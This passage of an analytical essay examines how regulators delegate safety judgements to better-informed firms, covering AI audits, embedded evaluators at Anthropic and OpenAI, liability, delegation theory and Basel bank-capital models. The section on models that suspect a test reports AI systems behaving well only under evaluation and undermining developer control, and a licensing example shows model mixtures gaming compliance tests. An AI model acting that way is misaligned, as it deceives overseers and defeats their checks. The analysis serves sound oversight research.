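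If the regulator does allow complex algorithms, the usefulness of its audit depends on which parts of the algorithm's behaviour the audit describes. Suppose a lender considers past defaults and whether a borrower has a credit line secured on a home. The credit line signals lower risk when the economy is healthy and higher risk in a slump. The lender uses its average effect, while a regulator worried about slumps wants it to count against the borrower. An audit of how the algorithm treats past defaults might describe much of its behaviour and still leave out its treatment of the credit line, which is the only point in dispute. Blattner and colleagues call an audit tool "agnostic" if it preserves as much information as possible about the algorithm's average behaviour, and "targeted" if it focuses on where the two sides' interests diverge.

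They tried both kinds on American credit records, training an algorithm on more than 500 pieces of information about each of over 200,000 borrowers. With no regulation, the lender approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. An agnostic audit reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and a targeted one almost eliminated it. Restricting the lender to a simple algorithm narrowed the gap by only 1 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

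An AI regulator following this advice would start with the tests on which a bad result would hurt the developer most, and with the choices that could make such a result less likely to appear. Apollo Research tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. But a targeted audit requires the regulator to know where the firm's bias lies. It could also miss a problem that neither side had thought of, which a broader audit might have found by accident.

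Outsiders can often see only what a model does, not how it works. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which rules a regulator can enforce with this "black-box" access. Their regulator charges a fee to enter the market and offers licences under which a provider's earnings depend on test results. Suppose the fee is $10 million and the licence is worth $20 million to a provider whose model passes a test. A provider with a bad model that passes 40% of the time expects to earn $8 million, less than the fee, so it stays out. A provider with a good model that passes 70% of the time expects to earn $14 million, so it enters. Chance affects any single test, but each provider knows its own model and decides for itself whether to enter.

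Such a scheme can keep out every non-compliant provider and keep in every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant (and the set of non-compliant results includes its boundary). A minimum average score meets this condition, but a checklist often does not. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 60% of dangerous requests in biology and more than 60% in hacking. Model A refuses 90% in biology and 40% in hacking, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 65% of both kinds and passes, although neither model has improved. A user who wants a dangerous answer can repeat the request until it reaches the model that is weaker in that area.

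Singh and colleagues suggest that the regulator could treat all such mixtures as non-compliant. That closes the gap but also drives out honest providers whose results look like a mixture. The difficulty affects many rules a safety regulator would want, including minimum standards for the group of users a model serves worst. A regulator with access to the models themselves, not only their answers, could see whether one system or two produced the results.

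Confidentiality need not prevent black-box testing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" trial, published in August, in which the audit organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini. Google never saw AVERI's questions, so it couldn't prepare the model for them, and AVERI never saw the model's weights. Google received a confidential report, but neither side published a safety score, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument gives readers reason to ask why. Outsiders also still had to trust Google for part of the process.

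### Assessors inside the companies

By late 2026, outside evaluators were also working inside two leading developers. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to its own employees'. It had promised stronger outside assessment in September and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what the six team members publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

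OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The partners' terms differ, and the terms of three assessments are public in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only |
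| What the company can keep out of the published report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether conclusions depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

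Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. The theory of disclosure supports this view. Readers can infer little from missing information if they can't tell whether the company removed something important, but they can draw their own conclusions if they are told that it did. Apollo has a similar right over what it learns from staff. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

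METR soon used its right. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and added that much of what it had seen could be interpreted in more than one way. Readers therefore know that the redacted evidence exists and that independent people have assessed it, but they can't assess it themselves.

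Even so, access revealed a detail that Anthropic's public statement had left vague. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in August Anthropic published a report stating that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, the central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it gave only a range, as a firm does in Crawford and Sobel's model, and an assessor with access could see where in that range the estimate lay.

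A reader with access can also find that a firm's evidence is weak, as METR did in an earlier review. Anthropic judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR (2026) was less critical in March, when it read an unredacted report on the risk that the same model would sabotage its users or developers, and judged that Anthropic had on the whole presented its evidence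 clearly.

Compared with the Gujarat reform, these arrangements do more to change who pays the assessors than who chooses them. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI picked its assessors, approves the individual Transluce staff who take part, and decides whether they may see more than the original agreement allows. Transluce also hopes to do a fuller assessment in 2027, and the two sides have yet to agree on the terms, so it has some reason to maintain good relations with OpenAI. However, it can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee will receive its findings without redactions. The published terms include nothing like Gujarat's random assignment or repeat measurements.

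The depth of access is also in dispute. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks much like ordinary contracting. That work may well make the models safer, but a regulator would learn little from it.

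### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Inspectors in Gujarat did not have this problem, because they could arrive unannounced and a chimney's smoke does not change when someone measures it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

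A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would do something dangerous in use. If the test always exposed such a model, a clean result would reduce that chance to zero. If a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well 80% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8%. Repeating the test may add little, because a model that recognises this kind of test will probably recognise it every time. The licences that Singh and colleagues propose would also fail here, because they sort providers by test results, and a dangerous model that behaves well under test produces the same results as a safe one.

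Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outsiders should do more than test the finished model shortly before release. One is evaluation awareness. The others are that some of the worst harms could occur while a company is still using a model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo also argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because these arose much earlier in development.

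Embedded assessors can look for evidence that nobody staged as a test. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' control, whether models have tried to do so in ordinary internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be visible. Transluce will read models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning they write before answering, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Reading these records is closer to an unannounced visit than a staged test is. But a model may suspect that someone is watching at other times too, and its written reasoning helps only as far as it reflects what the model is doing.

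Evaluation awareness can mislead the developer as well as the regulator. An audit can show that a company ran its tests properly and reported them faithfully, but not that the results were right. A cap beats a fixed rule only because it uses the firm's knowledge, and a developer whose model behaves well only under test has much less knowledge to offer. Its position is closer to the case of weak optimism in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, in which the regulator does better with a hard limit based on its own estimate of the danger.

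## What shapes the firm's interests and its effort to learn

The running example has treated the developer's bias as a fixed number and mostly taken its knowledge for granted. Both depend on what the developer stands to gain or lose. Laws on liability, tax and insurance may shrink the bias, so a regulator does not always have to work around it. Giving the developer more or less discretion also changes how hard it tries to find out whether its model is safe.

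### Harm that falls on other people

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) separate the harm an AI product does to its users from the harm it does to everyone else. Customers who expect a product to hurt them will pay less for it, so the developer has a reason to care about harm to users unless they overlook it. The developer has very little reason to care about harm to outsiders, such as victims of fraud that its product makes easier, because in the model it suffers from that harm only as much as any other member of a large population.

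A simple extension of the release example shows how this produces a bias. Suppose each step towards full release brings the same benefit, while harm begins at some point on the scale and grows with the square of the distance beyond it. Society does best to go slightly past that point, say by 0.1, where a further step would do as much harm as good. This is the level θ that the regulator wants. A developer that receives the whole benefit but pays for only half of the harm goes 0.2 past the point, so its bias is 0.1. More generally:

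- b = 0.1 × (share of benefit ÷ share of harm − 1)

If the developer receives the whole benefit, its bias is 0.2 when it pays for a third of the harm and 0.4 when it pays for a fifth. At a sixth, the bias reaches 0.5 and the regulator should leave the developer no discretion. A developer that receives half of the benefit and pays for half of the harm has no bias, so uncompensated harm creates bias only to the extent that it exceeds the benefits the developer cannot charge for.

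### Harm beyond the firm's means

Courts can order a developer to compensate everyone it hurts, but the developer may not have enough money to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. The firm may therefore take on activities that are too risky and take too little care over them.

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million, so society is better off if the developer takes the precaution. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million, and it does better to take the risk. The developer would have to be worth at least $50 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

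The gap widens with the size of the disaster. The same developer could pay for all of a $10 billion harm, but only a fifth of a $100 billion harm and a fiftieth of a $1 trillion harm. By the rough formula above, its limited means create no bias in the first case, a bias of 0.4 in the second and a bias far above 0.5 in the third. A regulator might reasonably give this developer wide discretion over modest harms and none over catastrophic ones.

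Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose the developer could instead spend $15 million to halve the risk. Under strict liability, this would reduce its expected loss by only $10 million, so it would not be worth doing, but under a negligence rule it would remove the whole $20 million. The choice of rule doesn't affect whether the developer takes the $50 million precaution, because removing the risk ends its liability under both. But a negligence rule requires a court to know what proper care is, which is hard when the developer understands the technology much better than anyone else.

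Insurance could cover the shortfall, but the developer has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for the full $100 billion would be $100 million, and four fifths of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the developer's victims. If the law required full cover and the insurer could check for the precaution, the developer would spend $50 million on it to save $100 million in premiums. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same with or without the precaution, and the developer would have even less reason to take care than if it were uninsured. Compulsory insurance therefore works best for safeguards that an outsider can verify, and can weaken the incentive to take care when safeguards depend on the firm's own diligence.

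### Rivals

Competition enlarges the bias when a more permissive release wins customers from other developers. The developer gains from these customers, but society gains little when people switch between similar products. For example, a developer might pay for half of any harm and have a bias of 0.1. If customers won from rivals make each step towards full release worth 50% more to it, its bias doubles to 0.2. Competition can also reduce the bias by lowering prices, so the developer keeps a smaller share of the product's benefit. But lower profits also leave it with fewer assets to lose in court.

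A limit that applies to every developer weakens the motive to race, because nobody can win customers by going beyond it. This may explain why Anthropic will not promise to take some safety measures alone.

Competition may also make it harder for a regulator to get reliable information from firms that understand a technology's effects better than it does. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper by Callander and Li in which competition has this effect, and the regulator becomes less likely to approve beneficial innovations as a result.

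### Liability or regulation

Liability resembles a free hand with a bill at the end, since the firm makes the decision and pays if harm follows. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether it works better than regulation:

- how much private parties and the authorities each know about the risk
- whether the party responsible could pay for the harm in full
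- whether it might escape being sued
- what each system costs to run

The case for liability is stronger when the firm knows more about the risk than the state does. Shavell (2011) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that the state does not have to estimate the expected harm if injurers pay for the harm that occurs. Regulation has the advantage when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or is unlikely to be sued. If victims of the $100 billion disaster had only an even chance of winning their case, perhaps because they could not prove which model was involved, the developer's expected loss would fall from $20 million to $10 million.

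The first three factors are all strong for frontier AI, so they do not all favour the same approach. Developers know more than officials, but the largest harms would exceed what developers could pay and might be hard to trace to them. For major hazards to health and the environment, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* favours direct constraints. The case for these constraints is strongest where the harm is too large for any firm to pay for.

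Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and liability gives firms too weak an incentive to take care. In the release example, liability reduces the developer's bias and a cap limits the damage from the bias that remains. If better enforcement raised the developer's share of the harm from a fifth to a half, its bias would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The regulator's loss under the best cap would fall from 0.075 to 0.009, and the best cap would rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

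### Taxing an optimist

A developer may also be too permissive because it thinks its model is safer than it is. If it overestimates the safe level by 0.2, it makes the same choices as a developer with a bias of 0.2. Making it pay for harm doesn't correct this, because it doesn't expect to cause much.

Suppose society puts the chance of a $10 billion harm at 1%, while the developer puts it at 0.2%. The developer would earn $50 million from the release. If the government taxes the developer only for actual damage, the developer expects to pay $20 million and goes ahead, even though society expects a loss of $100 million. An advance tax of $100 million, based on the government's estimate, would stop the release.

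Guerreiro and colleagues show that even a tax in advance can fail, because the developer can first run a limited trial of its product and choose how many people to include. The trial exposes society to some harm but may reveal whether a full release would be acceptable. An optimistic developer expects good news and therefore overvalues the trial. If a successful trial would lead to a release worth $1 billion, a developer that puts the chance of success at 90% values the information at $900 million, while a regulator that puts the chance at 50% values it at $500 million. The developer will therefore want to include too many people.

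The right tax on the trial would offset this difference, so the government would need to know what the developer expects. If asked, the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic than it was to pay less. A single tax rate based on developers' average optimism would be too high for some and too low for others.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule instead. The regulator either approves the product at once or limits the size of the trial, then allows or forbids full release after seeing the results. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome whatever the developer believes. No developer in the model is more pessimistic than the regulator, so each one runs the largest trial allowed. The rule also works when developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause, because it does not rely on their fear of having to pay.

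The result favours rules so strongly partly because the developer has no private information that would help the regulator. Both sides see the trial's results, and the developer's private optimism is not evidence about the danger, so the regulator loses no information by overruling the developer. The argument for test-then-approve is weaker if the developer learns things during the trial that the results do not show.

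### Why a firm with no say may not investigate

The strongest argument for discretion is that it gives a developer a reason to learn what it does not yet know about the safety of its models. A developer that must release every model at 0.5 gains nothing by finding out how safe each one is, so it will not do the research if it has to pay for it. The regulator will then have no better-informed firm to delegate to.

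Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent each spend effort trying to learn which of several projects is best. Some projects are so bad that neither would choose one without information. If their interests do not conflict too much, a principal that has learned nothing therefore approves whatever an informed agent proposes, which gives the agent real authority without formal authority.

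Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of finding its favourite release plan by itself, and that plan gives the developer 60% of the benefit of the developer's own favourite. If the regulator keeps the final say, the developer's research matters only when the regulator has found nothing, so successful research adds an average of 50% of the developer's best outcome. If the developer has the final say, success always gets it that best outcome, while failure still gets it 30% on average because the regulator may suggest a plan. Success then adds 70%, so the developer tries harder.

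The regulator gives up control in exchange for this extra effort. If delegating raises the developer's chance of success from 50% to 70%, the regulator gains only if the developer's favourite plan is worth at least about 78% as much to the regulator as the regulator's own favourite.

An understaffed regulator has less reason to hand over its formal powers. If the regulator had a 10% chance of discovering the best plan, successful research would be worth 90% of the best outcome to a developer without the final say and 94% to one with it. The difference is small because the developer already expects the regulator to approve almost anything it proposes. Aghion and Tirole count overload and urgent deadlines among the conditions that give subordinates real authority and encourage their initiative. The argument that delegation encourages initiative therefore applies most to a regulator capable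 enough to overrule the firm often.

### Ruling out the safe middle

A regulator can also encourage research by forbidding compromise decisions. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay 2005) considers an agent who agrees with the principal about every decision but must make all the effort to become informed. An uninformed agent will usually choose a compromise. If the principal forbids compromises, the agent expects a worse result from staying uninformed and so has more reason to learn.

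Szalay's numerical example fits a release decision. A model is dangerous with probability 3/8, moderately risky with probability 1/4 and safe with probability 3/8, and the developer can withhold it, release it partially or release it fully. Each side loses nothing from the right choice, 4 from a choice one step away and 16 from a choice two steps away. Without research, the developer chooses a partial release, for an average loss of 3. Research would eliminate that loss, so the developer does it only if the effort counts as a loss of less than 3.

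If the regulator forbids partial release, an uninformed developer loses 7 on average. An informed one loses 1, because it can no longer make the right choice for a middling model, so research is now worth 6 to the developer. If research costs between 3 and 6, the developer does it only because of the ban, and the regulator's average loss falls from 3 to 1. But the developer is worse off, and the two sides gain overall only if the research costs less than 4.

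Szalay compares forbidding middle decisions to a criminal trial in which a judge must either convict or acquit. The ban is most useful when the agent already cares a good deal about the decision but not quite enough, because an agent that cares very little will not respond and one that cares very much needs no encouragement. In one of his calculations, the best ban covers only about 4.5% of the range when all states are equally likely, and about 17% when nearly all the probability is at the two extremes. The ban also requires commitment, because both sides would want a middle decision after honest research has failed.

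### When the developer is also biased

In Ball and Gao's model, where a biased firm must work to learn the state θ, the best menu often caps the firm's decisions and also excludes decisions around the one it would prefer if uninformed. For a firm with a bias of 0.2 and θ spread evenly from 0 to 1, the preferred uninformed decision is 0.7.

The table applies their set-up to several rules, including an illustrative menu that has a cap of 0.9 and forbids releases between 0.6 and 0.8. The second column shows how much the developer's average loss falls if it learns θ. The last row assumes that a developer that learns θ can prove it.

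| Rule | Value of learning to the developer | Regulator's loss if the developer learns θ | Regulator's loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed release of 0.5 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Free hand | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.123 |
| Cap at 0.8 | 0.062 | 0.029 | 0.123 |
| Cap at 0.9 with a gap | 0.084 | 0.032 | 0.093 |
| Only the level it can prove safe | 0.533 | 0 | 0.333 |

A cap of 0.8 is best when the developer is informed, but it discourages research by blocking some of the releases that good news would justify. It also doesn't restrain an uninformed developer, which releases at 0.7, below the cap. The cap therefore does better than a fixed rule only if the developer has at least a 43% chance of learning θ.

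Adding the gap and raising the cap increases the value of learning by about a third compared with the cap of 0.8. An uninformed developer is equally happy with 0.6 and 0.8, and in the model it settles ties in the regulator's favour, so it chooses 0.6. The regulator loses slightly more when the developer is informed and considerably less when it is uninformed. This menu does better than the fixed rule if the chance of learning is above about 16%.

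The gap stops being useful when the bias is large. In this example, Ball and Gao find that some gap is best for any bias up to 1/4, whatever the research costs. Above about 0.36, the best menu is usually a plain range with a cap below the uninformed developer's favourite decision. If research is very expensive, the regulator may add a single release as a reward for discovering that a model is exceptionally safe. Few safety regulators would want to offer this release, which is so permissive that both sides think it excessive in every state.

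The last row of the table weakens the argument for discretion. A developer that may release only at the level it can prove safe has over six times as much to gain from research as one that can choose freely. It has little discretion, but its findings still determine what it may do. A fixed rule discourages research because it ignores the findings, whereas a regulator that can check them can respond to them without leaving the choice to the developer. This approach is too cautious when honest research fails, and the regulator may be tempted to relent afterwards. It also cannot be used for knowledge that nobody can verify, so discretion remains the main way to reward learning in those cases.

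### Effort that makes the model safer

Developers also work to make their models safer. In *Delegation with Endogenous States* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, 2024), the agent always learns the state, but its hidden effort changes which states are likely. The principal does best to restrict the agent's choice, even though both sides agree on the right decision in every state. If effort tends to raise the state, the best restriction is a floor on the decision. For example, a manager who must hire at least a certain number of people for a new branch will work harder to find enough customers to keep them busy.

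Applied literally to the release example, this would mean setting a minimum level of release, so that a developer that neglected safety would have to release a model more permissively than it wanted. That threat would do little to motivate a developer that already wants to release too permissively, and carrying it out would hurt the public. Restrictions that motivate an agent who shares the principal's aims can therefore be useless or dangerous when the agent does not share them.

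Other work comes after the decision, such as monitoring misuse and repairing safeguards once a model is in use. Helmut Bester and Daniel Krähmer studied such effort in *Delegation and Incentives* (2008). In their model, either the principal or the agent chooses a project, and the agent then decides how hard to work on it based on its pay and the project. They found that taking effort into account makes the principal less likely to delegate the choice, and that delegation is never best if limited liability protects the agent.

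This differs from Aghion and Tirole's result because the two models concern different kinds of effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent works before the decision to find the best project, and the prospect of being overruled discourages that work. Bester and Krähmer's agent works after the decision, when nobody can overrule the choice. The principal can encourage more of this effort by paying for success or choosing a project the agent likes, without giving up control.

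The two results also rest on different assumptions about pay. Aghion and Tirole assume in their main model that the agent does not respond to financial incentives, which leaves authority as a way to motivate it, while Bester and Krähmer's agent does respond to them. Limited liability alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since Aghion and Tirole's agent also has it.

An AI developer does both kinds of work. Aghion and Tirole's argument fits the open-ended research before a release, especially the search for dangers that no regulator has thought to ask about. Bester and Krähmer's argument fits the maintenance of safeguards after release. A regulator could therefore give a developer considerable freedom in how it investigates a model, but control the terms of release and, because companies respond to money, fine the developer when safeguards fail. These fines are again limited by what the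 developer can pay, so they motivate it least where the possible harm is greatest.

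## Evidence from banking, aviation and pollution control

Regulators were delegating safety judgements to better-informed firms long before AI developers began writing safety frameworks. Banks have estimated the risk of their own loans, aircraft makers have certified parts of their own designs, and factories have written their own plans for using fewer toxic chemicals. How firms used this discretion depended on what they stood to gain and how quickly outsiders could find out that a judgement was wrong.

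### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks tend to want less capital than is best for society, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout pass part of the cost of failure to others. International rules therefore set a minimum that rises with the riskiness of a bank's assets. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, wrote the first version in 1988. The committee sorted assets into a few broad categories and set one requirement for each, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a sound company as for one to a financially weak company.

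The second Basel accord, Basel II, let banks use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default, the chance that it would fail to pay within a year. A formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. Supervisors first had to approve the models that produced the estimates, but the bank designed them and supplied the judgements that went into them. A lower estimate meant less capital, so banks had a reason to underestimate the risk.

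*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks underreported risk when they used their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. The 2021 working paper covers 1,603 German banks, of which 45, mostly the largest, chose to use their own models after Basel II took effect in 2007. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. So for several years, a bank's risk estimates determined the capital it needed for some of its loans but not for others, though it had to report estimates for both.

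The table shows averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| Loans | Estimated probability of default | Actual default rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate did not affect capital | 2.62% | 2.17% | 7.9% |
| Estimate affected capital | 1.76% | 2.59% | 8.8% |

The banks overestimated the chance of default where their estimates did not affect capital requirements and underestimated it where they did. Because the two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. A company's chance of default does not depend on which bank estimates it, but banks' estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements. Correcting an error of that size would have raised the capital requirement for the median loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

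The total shortfall was larger because banks understated risk most for the loans they reported as safest, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital the most. In the safest quarter of loans, banks estimated an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised required capital for the unsecured part of the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

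Banks charged higher interest on the loans they had told supervisors were safer, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than reported. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower risk estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did. When the rules let banks estimate other things as well as the probability of default, such as how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted, their capital requirements matched their actual losses less well.

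Supervisors missed this large error partly because it came mainly from loans made after the reform, for which they had no earlier figures to compare. Banks didn't cut their estimates for existing loans when the new system took over, which would have attracted attention. Supervisors also reviewed models one at a time and could not see the interest rate on each loan. Nobody in charge of approving the models had combined the existing information that exposed the bias.

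Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, and they discuss more innocent explanations. For instance, a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will tend to offer it the best terms and win its business, so the bank's loans will look safer than they are even if nobody intended this. That doesn't explain the higher interest rates, though. Behn and colleagues also don't claim that the reform did more harm than good. Banks that used their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, and the models still distinguished riskier borrowers from safer ones, slightly better than the estimates that did not affect capital. The banks resemble the developer in the release example, whose choices reveal what it knows but are consistently too permissive.

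### The most biased banks were the weakest

American data show more directly how a bank's capital affects its risk estimates. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos compared banks that had jointly made the same loan, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

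Because several banks reported on each loan, Plosser and Santos could measure how far each bank's estimates were from the group's median. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates of default probability were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between low-capital and high-capital banks was as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-adjusted size of a typical loan by a third.

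The pattern was weaker for listed companies, about which outsiders already know a good deal. It remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it does not simply reflect a permanent difference between bold and cautious banks. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks left out relevant information as well as skewing the result.

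Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with one another, not with later defaults, so they could not tell whose were right. The German study fills this gap. Some of the banks in Plosser and Santos's sample were also still preparing to use their models to set capital. But their finding matters for delegation because the bias b, which the basic model treats as constant, grew as a bank came closer to its regulatory limit. The banks most likely to fail were therefore also the least reliable judges of their own risk. The discretion a regulator gives a firm in good times may be too generous when the firm gets into difficulty.

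### The output floor

In 2013 the Basel Committee itself reported that the models gave different results when 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the choice of model could move the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026, *Do Not Blame Basel*). In 2017 the Committee agreed on a limit called the output floor.

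A bank must now calculate its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total on which its capital requirement depends, in two ways. One calculation uses its approved models and the other uses only the regulator's standard weights. The bank then takes whichever is higher:

- the total from its own models
- 72.5% of the total from the standard weights

In the Committee's example, a bank's models produce a total of 76 and the standard weights produce 140. The bank must use 101.5, which is 72.5% of 140. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs 8.12 in capital instead of the 6.08 it would need under its own models. A bank without approved models would need 11.2.

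The bank's discretion is bounded, because its models can reduce the standard total by at most 27.5%. This floor on capital limits how permissive the bank can be, so it corresponds to a cap in the release example. Unlike the cap in the theory, the floor moves with the regulator's own rough measure of risk, so a bank with riskier types of loan faces a higher floor even though the regulator knows little about any single borrower.

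The floor also applies to the total rather than to each kind of loan. If the standard total is 100 for mortgages and 100 for company loans, the floor is 145, and a bank could meet it with a model total of 50 for mortgages and 95 for companies. The floor can therefore leave a model that greatly underestimates risk uncorrected if another model produces high enough figures. A separate minimum for each estimate of default probability deals with part of this problem, but the minimum for company loans is 0.05%, still below the 0.06% that German banks reported on average for their safest quarter.

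The standard weight is the same for most companies without a credit rating, so when the floor binds, a bank again needs as much capital to lend to a safe one as to a risky one. It may then choose the risky one because it pays more interest. The theory predicts this problem, because a firm's decision stops responding to what the firm knows when a cap binds.

### Where the floor stands in 2026

Eurofi (2026), a European think tank on financial regulation, reports that by October 2025 almost all the Committee's members had put the 2017 agreement into their own rules, and that adoption of the floor was nearly complete. But most of it has yet to take effect. The European Union set the floor at 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and it will reach 72.5% only in 2030. At 55%, the bank in the Committee's example must use a total of 77, barely more than the 76 from its models. Britain published its final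 rules in January 2026 and will start applying them in January 2027 (Eurofi, 2026).

The EU also allows temporary exceptions, some of which return part of the decision to the bank. Until the end of 2032, a company without a credit rating receives a lower standard weight if the bank itself estimates the company's default probability at 0.5% or less. If a bank understated risk by 22%, as German banks did, a company with a true probability of 0.6% would qualify. The exceptions could last until 2036 if the EU extends them.

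Unlike the EU, US regulators proposed in March 2026 to stop the largest banks from using their own models for most purposes, except for estimating trading losses. Arnal and Lannoo point out that the floor would then have little effect, since there would be few models to limit. In delegation theory's terms, the US proposal is closer to a fixed rule than the cap the EU has chosen.

European banks want a looser cap. In 2026 the European Commission asked whether it should make the exceptions permanent, change the 72.5%, or apply the floor to whole banking groups rather than to each subsidiary. Wilkes (2026) reported in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* that France's regulator wants permanent changes and that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands have resisted. Walker (2026) found in *Rewriting the output floor* that making the temporary relief permanent would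 reduce requirements the most by 2033. In November the European Banking Authority aimed to advise on revisions to the capital rules before the end of the year, according to *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* (Wilkes, 2026).

A senior official at the French regulator has argued that supervisors have already dealt with the differences between banks' models by reviewing and repairing them (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). The European Central Bank's largest supervisory project, which examined banks' models between 2016 and 2021, gives this some support. It produced more than 5,000 findings and raised the risk-weighted assets covered by those models by about 12%, or €275 billion. Arnal and Lannoo reply that large differences remained afterwards, so a limit on the total is still necessary.

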